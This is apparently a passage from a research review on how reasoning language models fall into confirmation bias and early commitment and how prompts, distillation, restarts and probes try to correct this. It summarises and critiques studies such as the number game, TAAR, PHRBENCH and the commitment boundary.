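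Jhaveri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game that opens with 12, −36, −36, where the hidden rule is that all numbers are even. Under the plain instructions, the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal, tries 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, and keeps its guess. Under Dual-Goal, it starts with the same guess but tries 2-4-6. This is DAX, so the model changes its guess to "all even".

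With the two prompts, average success rose from 42% to 56%. The abstract gives these figures right after mentioning eleven models, but they match the average of the six settings with thinking only. Both prompts helped in all six, with averages of 55% for Think-in-Opposites and 57% for Dual-Goal. In the five settings without thinking, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. The results for Qwen3-32B show the contrast:

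| Qwen3-32B | Success, no thinking | Ratio, no thinking | Success, thinking | Ratio, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Think-in-Opposites | 36% | 0.63 | 61% | 0.54 |
| Dual-Goal | 10% | 0.46 | 60% | 0.77 |

Dual-Goal also reduced success for Qwen3-14B without thinking, from 23% to 13%, and very slightly for Llama-3.3-70B. When Qwen3-32B played under Dual-Goal without thinking, all of its successes came on the opening guess, and 45 rounds of feedback led to no others. A likely reason is that these models write only about 5 to 25 tokens per turn, barely enough for the guess or triple, while thinking models write a thousand or more and have room to work out what an opposite would be.

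The higher ratios are not surprising, since Think-in-Opposites ends with an instruction to test triples that contradict the model's idea. The gain in success is more interesting. The game requires a guess in every round, so no model could achieve this gain by declining to answer. The prompts therefore changed how the models explored, but they didn't necessarily make the models better at recognizing the right rule, because a model that states it in round 10 and abandons it in round 11 still counts as successful.

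It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the contradicting tests. With Think-in-Opposites, the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% while its ratio stayed at about 0.37. Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the three Qwen3 models, with thinking on, a list of the rules that fit the opening triple and told them that all were equally likely. In this version, Think-in-Opposites doubled Qwen3-32B's ratio from 1.0 to 2.0, but its success rate rose only from 77% to 79%. Qwen3-14B's ratio more than doubled, and its success rate did not change. The researchers suspect that the shorter, easier game left too little room for a better strategy to matter. Alternatively, the prompt may help in the full game mainly by making models think of alternative rules, which the list already supplied.

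### Training the habit into the model

Because each task needs its own prompt, Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the behaviour permanent through distillation, with a prompted model as the teacher and an unprompted one as the student.

The teacher played 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, using rules that don't occur in the test games. Each of the 72,000 turns in which it tested a triple became a training example. The student saw the game history up to that turn, with plain instructions instead of the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and next triple token by token. The examples included unsuccessful games but left out the turns where the teacher stated its guess, so the student learned how to test rules rather than which rules tend to be right. The researchers did not distil Dual-Goal because it changes the format of the answers.

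After Qwen3-32B learned from its own prompted games, its success rate without the prompt rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 61% it had reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% with the same method, a gain just short of statistical significance. It reached 59% when it learned from the larger model's prompted games instead. However, it also reached 44% after learning from games the larger model had played under the plain instructions, so more than half of the improvement to 59% came from imitating a stronger player, regardless of the prompt.

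To see whether the habit carried over to other tasks, the researchers used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists invented to study how children reason about causes. Some objects, called "blickets", switch on a machine. The model chooses which objects to place on it, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects are blickets and what combination of them switches it on. For example, one blicket may be enough, or it may take all of them.

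After training only on the number game, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of 192 Blicket games, up from 57%, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. The original model did better still, solving 86%, when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the Blicket test. The training had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B, whose success rate rose from 32% to 34%. The version with the larger teacher reached 38%, but that increase from 32% could be due to chance.

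The other new task was correcting wrong answers in competition mathematics. Whenever a model answered a problem incorrectly, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. After the training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, eventually solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, up from 33%, and 40% of those in the harder BeyondAIME, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on BeyondAIME, but neither change was statistically significant.

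AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's gain there amounts to eight more solved. The researchers also did not give the mathematics test to a model trained on its own unprompted games, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the habit of seeking counterexamples or just from practice in long exchanges with feedback. The models received outside feedback when an answer was wrong, so they only had to try something else and didn't have to notice their own errors. Finding a mistake inside a single chain of thought, without such feedback, is harder.

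### Bias in using evidence

The number game measures which evidence a model looks for. Two other studies measure what a model does with reasoning or evidence it already has.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave multiple-choice questions to three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They first had each model answer directly, without any reasoning, and took the probabilities it assigned to the options as its prior belief. To measure the strength of the belief, they used entropy:

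entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over all options) ÷ log(number of options)

Normalized entropy is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. If a model assigns 90% probability to one of five options and 2.5% to each of the other four, the normalized entropy is 0.29, which indicates a fairly strong belief.

The researchers then split chain-of-thought answering into two stages, in which the model first writes its reasoning and then draws an answer from it. Four larger models read each piece of reasoning and voted on which option it supported. The votes let the researchers tell whether a wrong answer came from misguided reasoning or from ignoring what the reasoning supported.

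Prior belief was related to both stages. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, Mistral-7B's reasoning was shorter when the model's belief was strong. It also explained the favoured answer more, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others, and more often concluded in favour of the model's first choice. This pattern resembles the defence of 2005 in the Mylopoulos chain.

The most direct evidence for the second stage comes from an experiment by Wan and colleagues. They gave OLMo2-7B the reasoning Mistral-7B had produced for CommonsenseQA questions, using only questions where that reasoning supported a different answer from the one OLMo2-7B preferred. OLMo2-7B adopted the answer the reasoning supported in 78% of cases when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83% and 51%.

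This resistance can be reasonable, since a well-founded belief should be harder to overturn than a hunch. The researchers picked these questions because the reasoning disagreed with the model's belief, whether or not the reasoning was correct, so a model that rightly rejected a bad argument also counts as resistant. Most of the other results are correlations, and the study doesn't cover models trained to write long chains of thought.

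Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, avoid the problem of good and bad arguments by generating conversations in which a formal procedure determines the right answer after every new piece of information. They use invented words so that models can't rely on what they already know. In a simplified example, a model learns that the zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium, and that titanium things are generally heavy. If asked whether this information supports the claim that the zibber is heavy, the model should answer yes. It then learns that this zibber is not made of titanium, which removes the support and changes the right answer to no.

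This is default reasoning, in which general rules hold until an exception turns up. For turns where the model had just answered yes, Sadhu and colleagues compared its accuracy after information that strengthened the claim with its accuracy after information that weakened it.

| Default reasoning | Right after welcome information | Right after unwelcome information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
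| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 97.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% |

GPT-5.1's gap of more than 93 points was the largest among the nine models. Its gap was much smaller, 25 points, in a second type of task where subcategories inherit properties from their categories. Sadhu and colleagues list GPT-5.1 as a standard model, not a reasoning model, and instructed all models to output a single word. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform if it could reason before answering.

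Thinking almost closed the gap for Qwen3-32B, though its accuracy on welcome information also fell by more than nine points. Thinking does not reliably close the gap, since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and still had a gap of 67 points. The near-zero gap of Qwen3-32B also needs checking, because the gap can depend on the order of the questions. Each update in these conversations comes with a second question, about whether the update strengthens or weakens the claim. Gemma-4-MoE, a Google model, also showed no gap until Sadhu and colleagues put this second question first, when it showed a gap of 26 points. They did not repeat the experiment with the thinking version of Qwen3-32B.

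The gap can also have causes other than confirmation bias. After welcome information, the model only has to repeat its yes, so a model with a general preference for yes would show a huge gap without defending any belief. And "unknown" counts as a wrong answer after unwelcome information, even though it means the model has given up its yes. This may explain an odd result for GPT-5-mini. When the right answer changed between the start and the end of a stretch of conversation, the model wrongly kept its first answer only 2% of the time, which doesn't suggest that it clings to its beliefs. GPT-5.1 did so 43% of the time, so there is more reason to call it stubborn.

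The number game, the swapped reasoning and the invented zibbers test different things. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B had the lowest ratio of all eleven settings under the plain instructions of the number game, yet it had almost no trouble accepting contrary information in default reasoning. A model can therefore be poor at looking for contrary evidence but good at using it when it is supplied, so a remedy that works on one test may have no effect on another.

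### Factual questions give no feedback

In the number game, every test, such as 1-2-3, gives the model new and reliable information, whatever result it predicted. When a model answers a factual question from memory, no outside source checks its tests. If gpt-oss-20b had tried to refute the year 2005 for Mylopoulos, it would have had to generate the evidence itself. It had already invented one CV and might have invented another that listed 2008. Counter-evidence from memory can be as false as supporting evidence, and may even lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

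Asking for counter-evidence could still help if the model has the relevant knowledge but isn't using it. In the chain about The Ark, gpt-oss-20b wrote down the right release dates and then dismissed them. Prompting it to assume the opposite of what it believed about the dates might have led it to Handsome Jack.

Giving a model outside facts makes the two situations more alike. Wan and colleagues tested this on 229 yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts. A chain of thought raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had to recall the facts and by 7.4 points when the researchers supplied them. Llama3-8B showed a similar difference, but OLMo2-7B benefited slightly less from a chain of thought when it was given the facts. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

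A search tool would come even closer to Wason's game, because the model could choose a query that might prove it wrong, such as a search for AAAI Fellows elected before 2001. Jhaveri and colleagues did not try their prompts or trained models on factual questions, with or without search, and they list question answering and tool use among the settings that still need testing. Their experiments show that prompts and training can make a model look for counterexamples when it can get feedback from an outside source. It remains untested whether the same habit reduces invented support when a model can rely only on its memory.

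## Cutting out the first mistake and restarting the reasoning

After reaching an answer, reasoning models often write "let me double-check" and go over the problem again, which ought to catch early mistakes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) measured how often this helps. The researchers collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line containing a proposed answer, and human checkers who reviewed a sample of these marks agreed with 94% of them. The researchers then compared each proposed answer with the next one in the same chain.

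In more than 90% of these comparisons, the model had confirmed its answer. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2%. The models spent between 17% and 48% of their tokens after the first answer, which raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They also re-examined their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates the value of self-checking, because many of the answers were already right. Another experiment gives a better measure. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 80.9% when a small detector stopped it as soon as it proposed an answer, and 84.7% when it ran to the end. So the model got about 19 in 100 problems wrong at first, and further reasoning corrected about four of them, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

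Training on examples of successful correction did not teach models to correct themselves more often. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning chains for the same 6,000 problems and varied how many of the chains moved from a wrong answer to a right one. The trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only 4% to 6% of the time, whether none or all of their training chains included such a correction. The researchers also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found that nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers.

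Models can repeat a mistake even after learning they have made one. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models invent trick questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. When a question broke a rule, for instance by copying a published question, the model had to explain the failure, write itself some advice and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts had the same kind of fault as the first. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

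### How much depends on the first step

If models seldom repair a bad start, it may be better to replace it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first measured how much the start matters. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer AIME questions 64 times each and kept the 38 questions it got right only some of the time. They then cut each chain after the first step and made the model answer at once (a "forced early answer"). The complete chain ended with the right answer 79.7% of the time when the early answer was right, but only 39.7% of the time when the early answer was wrong.

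Liao and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty, because hard questions could cause both bad first steps and bad final answers. The gap remained. In the hardest group, the complete chains were right 57% of the time after a right early answer and 14% after a wrong one. However, an early answer can be wrong even when the first step contains no mistake, because the step may be unfinished and the model has to guess.

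In a second experiment, the researchers planted a mistake. They took a model's correct final explanation, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They put this text at the start of a new reasoning chain and let the model continue. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the unaltered text and 28.5% of the time from the altered text. The much larger Qwen3-235B dropped from 100% to 78.7%.

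They discard bad beginnings before the model uses many tokens on them. The model writes the first 512 tokens of 64 reasoning chains, and a reward model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning picks the best 16. The reasoning model completes only those, and they take the most common final answer. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 67.8% when it completed all 64 chains and 65.6% when it completed 16 without selection. The method used 28% of the tokens needed to complete all 64.

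Results for five other models were similar, so the main benefit is less computation. The method also depends on a reward model that can identify a promising start. For the Mylopoulos question, a reward model that lacked information about when AAAI named its first Fellows would have little basis for scoring one beginning above another.

### What counts as a trap

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes "thinking traps", in which a model commits to something wrong and its later checks and alternative attempts fail to undo it. The paper's method, Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart (TAAR), is meant to cut the chain of reasoning just before the mistake, keep the sound part, and restart from there.

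A wrong commitment is an erroneous assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification that severely restricts the reasoning after it. The term doesn't cover arithmetic slips. In one geometry problem, a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle, and built its solution on that. When its reasoning was cut just before the assumption and restarted, the model worked out the shape again and solved the problem.

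To study traps, Chen and colleagues collected 6,000 chains from four reasoning models on 1,500 mathematics problems that at least one of the models had failed. They split each chain into numbered segments, roughly one per paragraph. Another language model, GLM-4.7, read each chain together with the correct answer and identified the earliest segment with a wrong commitment. It also listed later segments in which the reasoning model questioned the commitment, checked it or tried another approach. Two people reviewed 100 of these labels and reached 93% agreement.

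The second label, escape probability, measures how likely the model is to recover without help. The researchers cut a chain after the trap, preferably where the model was checking its work, and had the model write new continuations from there. They did this 36 times per chain:

escape probability = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ 36

If nine continuations succeed, the escape probability is 0.25.

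GLM-4.7 found traps in 89% of a sample of 484 failed chains. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. Of the traps the researchers located, 44.4% were in the first fifth of the chain.

The 89% figure comes from selected hard problems, assessed by a judge that knew the answers. The judge also had instructions to identify exactly one trap, although it could report none. A reader who knows the answer can find an earliest wrong assumption in almost any failed solution. The figure therefore shows that most of these failures contained an uncorrected wrong assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption kept the model from reaching the right answer.

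Chen and colleagues tested that by cutting failed chains at different points and letting the models continue. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| Model | Cut at the trap | Cut at a later self-check | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong commitment clearly works better than leaving it in and hoping the model corrects it. But cutting at the trap usually removes more text too, and the comparison doesn't include chains restarted from the beginning. Because many traps come early, some of the benefit may come from starting almost from scratch.

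Even with the best cut, more than four in five attempts failed. Deleting a wrong assumption doesn't stop a model from making it again.

### When to restart, and how hard

TAAR has to work without knowing the right answer, so Chen and colleagues trained a small diagnostic model to predict both labels. They started from Qwen3-4B and used 3,661 labelled chains. The diagnostic model reads the problem and the numbered segments, then outputs the position of the trap and the escape probability. TAAR uses the probability to choose one of three responses:

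| Predicted escape probability | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | Leave the chain alone |
| Between 0.1 and 0.6 | Cut before the trap and continue with normal settings |
| 0.1 or less | Cut before the trap, then make the model's word choice more random or add an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch |

The researchers tested the method on five mathematics and science benchmarks, with four chains per question.

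| Model | Accuracy without restarts | Accuracy with TAAR | Change in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.6% | +1.7 | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% | +4.6 | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.0% | 68.5% | +1.5 | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.6% | 79.2% | −1.4 | 20% |

These gains don't come from abstention, since the benchmarks reward only right answers. TAAR therefore changes the reasoning itself, but the improvement is modest. TAAR also uses more computation than the baseline, even though both use the same number of chains. A simpler method, using a reward model to pick the best of the four chains, scored 50.0% with Qwen3-4B and 66.0% with R1-Distill-Qwen-8B.

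One reason for the small gains is that the diagnostic model often fails to detect the trap or locates it wrongly. It detected 99% of the traps in Qwen3-4B's chains but only 56% of those in gpt-oss-120b's. When it detected one, it identified the exact segment 29% of the time and was off by more than nine segments on average, in chains of about 56. Cutting too late leaves the wrong commitment in the chain, while cutting too early, or restarting a chain that was going well, discards good work. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result with gpt-oss-120b partly to this lost work, as the model often already has a nearly correct solution.

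Tests of separate parts of the method suggest that whether to restart matters more than exactly where. On four of the benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b averaged about 71.5% without restarts and 73.9% with TAAR. Cutting at a fixed point three quarters of the way through gave 73.1%. Restarting at every detected trap, regardless of the escape probability, lowered the average to 69.1%.

Chen and colleagues did not test factual questions. In the Mylopoulos chain, the natural place to cut would be just before the claim that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001. But if gpt-oss-20b never learned the right year, restarting there would probably produce another guess. TAAR also can't be used on systems that hide their reasoning, because it has to read and cut the chain.

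### Planted mistakes and a model's own

The failed restarts suggest that wrong commitments are hard to undo, but in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that models recover from mistakes quite easily. They took correct chains from nine open reasoning models and interrupted each one at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they inserted or altered text, then had the same model generate eight continuations. The changes included a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and a passage from Wikipedia.

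In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the worst at recovering. The strongest models recovered even from five wrong steps in a row.

Expressions of doubt seem to play a part in how models recover from errors. About 15% of the sentences in undisturbed reasoning chains express doubt about what came before. After a planted error, the share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model rephrase the chain without changing its meaning, doubt fell to about 7%. Accuracy also dropped, more consistently than after any other change, so a confident style alone can apparently make a model less careful.

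A model can doubt its reasoning and still fail to recover, as the Mylopoulos chain shows. Adding "Wait" also does little against a plausible mistake. On logic problems, it raised recovery from a planted wrong step by less than one percentage point. It helped more, by up to 20 points, when the planted text was the start of an unrelated chain of thought.

Earlier studies found models less robust. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), models were good at recognizing irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model corrected some planted errors, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

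The type of planted text may explain part of the disagreement. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually recovered in von Recum and colleagues' tests but did badly in Liao and colleagues' tests. A single wrong step clashes with the correct work before it. Liao and colleagues instead planted what looked like a finished solution with a wrong number in it, which gives a model less reason to look for a mistake.

The choice of problems also matters. Von Recum and colleagues started from correct chains and used only problems that all nine models had solved. Any failure therefore comes from the planted text, but the model can already solve the problem. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, studied chains in which the model made the mistake itself.

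Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, directly compared planted and natural errors. They trained three small models on multiplication problems and 4×4 Sudokus. In a fifth of the examples, they planted wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct examples.

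On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognized 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

The planted errors were fairly realistic. For multiplication, the program that generated them could reproduce more than 95% of the natural errors exactly. But the program placed errors at random, while natural errors occur where the model tends to go wrong. When the model retries such a step, it may still rate the wrong version as the most likely.

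Another possibility is that models are reluctant to correct their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. He calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own instead of the user's, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%, so the models could correct these errors but usually didn't. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary examples rarely show a writer correcting a mistake, while chains from reasoning models often do.

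These errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving such an error out of the model's own text therefore rarely helps, possibly because the model doesn't know enough to recognize the error wherever it appears.

Models do seem to have more trouble recovering from their own errors than from planted ones, but reluctance to self-correct probably explains only a small part of this. A planted error interrupts a solution that the model could have completed, whereas its own errors often reflect gaps in its knowledge or habits in its reasoning, which remain after a restart. That would explain why most of Chen and colleagues' restarts failed even when the wrong commitment was gone.

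### When the false premise comes from outside

A model can also start from a mistake that it didn't make, such as a false statement in a document or in another model's output. *PHRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark from the National University of Singapore and other universities, covers this case with 460 questions about chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. For each question, the researchers wrote one true piece of background information and several false ones. The false ones contradict a scientific rule, misstate a condition of the task, or bring in outdated theories.

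Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with false background than with true background. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. The researchers sorted the responses by whether the model accepted the false statement, worked around it or explicitly corrected it. GPT-5.2 corrected it in 4% of responses and Qwen3-235B in 39%, the highest rate. For 11 of the models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the statement and gave the right answer.

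A low correction rate isn't necessarily a failure, since a model can ignore a false statement without correcting it and still answer correctly. The researchers say larger models are more vulnerable, and in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, the larger models did lose a greater share of their correct answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the drop in accuracy grew from 4 points for the smallest model to 8 for the largest, but the largest also started with about twice the accuracy, so each lost roughly 15% of its correct answers.

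The responses in this benchmark were short, averaging about 45 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 415 for Qwen3-235B, so they don't show whether a long chain of thought would help a model reject the false premise or give it more room to build on that premise.

### Detecting a mistake as it happens

To restart at the right moment, a system has to notice quickly that the reasoning has gone wrong. TAAR relies on a second model that reads the chain. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the reasoning model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The study tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on existing question sets, including multi-step factual questions.

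Claude 4.5 gave every sentence in the chains two labels. The first marks whether the sentence itself introduces a wrong or unsupported claim, and the second marks whether the reasoning up to that point depends on such claims. In the Mylopoulos chain, both labels would be positive for the sentence about 2001. The second should then stay positive, even for true sentences, until the model corrects the mistake. Lu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the two labels from the hidden states.

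Given a random faulty sentence and a random sound one, the first probe scored the faulty one higher 87% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. At the end of the chain, the second probe correctly classified whether the answer was a hallucination in 78% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 76% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for a distilled DeepSeek model. About 73% of Llama's answers were hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer would have done nearly as well on that model.

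Early mistakes were the hardest to detect. In Llama's reasoning chains, the first probe caught only about a third of the faulty sentences in the first third, compared with more than 80% in the last third. This is a serious drawback for restarts, because nearly half of the traps in Chen and colleagues' data were in the first fifth.

In Lu and colleagues' example chains, the second probe's score rose quickly after a mistake but fell only after several sentences of correction. They take this as a sign that a hallucinated state is hard to leave. But the probe learned from Claude's labels and from a training rule that made it respond to alarms from the first probe, so the slow decline may come partly from the method rather than the model's reasoning.

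Such an alarm could trigger a restart, a search for evidence or an "I don't know". Lu and colleagues tested only detection and left open how to use it to correct the reasoning. Their probes also need access to hidden states, so outsiders can't use them on models available only through a company's interface.

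## Rewarding reasoning that settles on its answer gradually

Restarts repair a chain of thought after it has gone wrong. Training could instead make a model less likely to settle on an answer too early, but rewarding this requires a way to detect when the model has settled. The text of the chain is a poor guide, because a model can write "let me double-check" long after its answer has stopped changing, or strongly favor an answer it hasn't written down yet.

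Researchers therefore force the model to answer early, as Liao and colleagues did to judge first steps. They cut the chain at some point, add the marker that ends the model's thinking and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's answer. Repeating this at many points shows how the answer develops. If the model gives its eventual answer when the chain is cut at 10% and at every later point, the remaining 90% of the chain didn't change the answer.

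This method works less well when a model can decline to answer, because the added phrase pushes it to give an answer. gpt-oss-20b would probably have named a year for John Mylopoulos at any point in its reasoning, even when it was closer to answering "I don't know".

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They forced each model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning, then recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it, measured as the probability of the answer's first token.

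Confidence rarely grew steadily. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's confidence mostly stayed near its starting level and then jumped close to its final level. The biggest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times as large as the second biggest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the biggest rise the "commitment boundary". Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

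Before the boundary, the models often deliberated. In many chains, gpt-oss-20b was confident in one or more other answers and then dropped them. After the boundary, it kept expressing doubt, but the forced answer hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it.

They checked this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is a little uneven because, with early changes, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text in which to recover. With late changes, it could still rely on the intact early part. The later text can have some influence, since the model kept its answer in only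 72% of runs when they changed half of the later numbers.

Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless. They measured only its effect on a forced answer, and it might also help a model gauge its confidence or deal with follow-up questions. On a factual question, for example, the later text could affect whether the model answers "2005" or "I don't know", even if it never changes the year. When they used a small detector to stop chains at the boundary, accuracy on the logic puzzles fell from 97% to 86%, although the detector sometimes stopped a chain too soon.

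The study provides little evidence about how wrong answers form, because the researchers kept only chains in which reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence in the right answer. This would have excluded chains that start with a wrong guess and support it to the end.

### A first guess can also cause too much doubt

A model does not always stick with a wrong first guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without thinking, to capture their first impressions. They then compared these answers with the one each model reached by reasoning normally.

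On hard problems, the first impressions were nearly always wrong, and the reasoning usually overrode them. DeepSeek-R1 got 3.3% of the AIME 2024 problems right without thinking and 76.7% with it. But the first impressions still had an effect. When they were far from the reasoned answer, the chains were 21% to 43% longer, and most of the extra text came after the model had reached an answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1's first impression was that the letter r appears twice in "strawberry". It then correctly counted three but kept suspecting a mistake.

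Dang and colleagues tested whether the first impression causes the extra checking by planting first impressions in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They trained the model on statements that gave the answers to particular letter-counting questions, then asked it those questions. For comparison, they trained other copies on statements about different questions.

| First impression | Average length without planting | Average length with planting | Accuracy without planting | Accuracy with planting |
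|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted right answer | 601 tokens | 412 tokens | 67.0% | 76.6% |
| Planted wrong answer | 356 tokens | 455 tokens | 89.5% | 83.4% |

A wrong first impression mainly cost the model time, but in about 6 of 100 questions it also cost the right answer.

In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the chain contained an answer. This shortened the reasoning after that point by a third to a half. Accuracy hardly changed on letter counting, but on AIME 2025 it rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, or three more of the 30 problems. The researchers suspect that rereading the question returns the model to its first guess, because its attention to the question rises sharply just before it writes words such as "wait". Existing methods for shortening chains did not remove this effect of the first guess.

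This is nearly the opposite of what happened with Mylopoulos, and the type of question may explain the difference. A model can count letters or work through a mathematics problem without relying on its initial guess, so its answer can conflict with that guess. It has no independent way to work out a date it never learned, so there is little to contradict its first guess. Making a model doubt itself more could therefore help in one case and waste effort in the other.

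### Early commitment and flawed reasoning

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between early commitment and mistakes in the reasoning chain. They used two models with 32 billion parameters, one a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They made the model answer several times at each of eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the way through each chain, and recorded how often these answers matched its final answer.

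They then calculated the rank correlation between this agreement and the position in the chain. The correlation is 1 if agreement rises at every point and near 0 if agreement shows no trend. They classified chains with a correlation below 0.4 as prematurely confident and the rest as gradual. Another language model, o3-mini, split each chain into single statements and checked for flaws, such as a misread question or an unsupported conclusion.

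| Benchmark | Flaws per premature chain | Flaws per gradual chain |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Only CommonsenseQA shows a large gap. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at right answers and moved the cut-off to 0.5, with flaws in 12.5% of the premature chains and 3.7% of the gradual ones. So wrong answers don't fully explain the link between premature chains and flawed reasoning.

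However, the correlation can count a chain as gradual even when the model settled almost at once. If agreement jumps from 0 to 1 after the first tenth of the chain and stays there, the correlation is 0.5, which counts as gradual. Scalena and colleagues found that confidence tends to jump, so this could affect many chains.

The flaw counts depend on a language model's judgment, and one of the published examples looks mistaken. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. Gai and colleagues illustrate it with a question about which idea James, a man who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might *not* like. The model writes that James would probably favour a "control model", then answers "manual". The researchers treat this as a contradiction, but the question requires the model to pass over an idea that James would favour. A second judge, DeepSeek-R1,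 also found more flaws in the premature chains, which makes the overall pattern more credible than this example.

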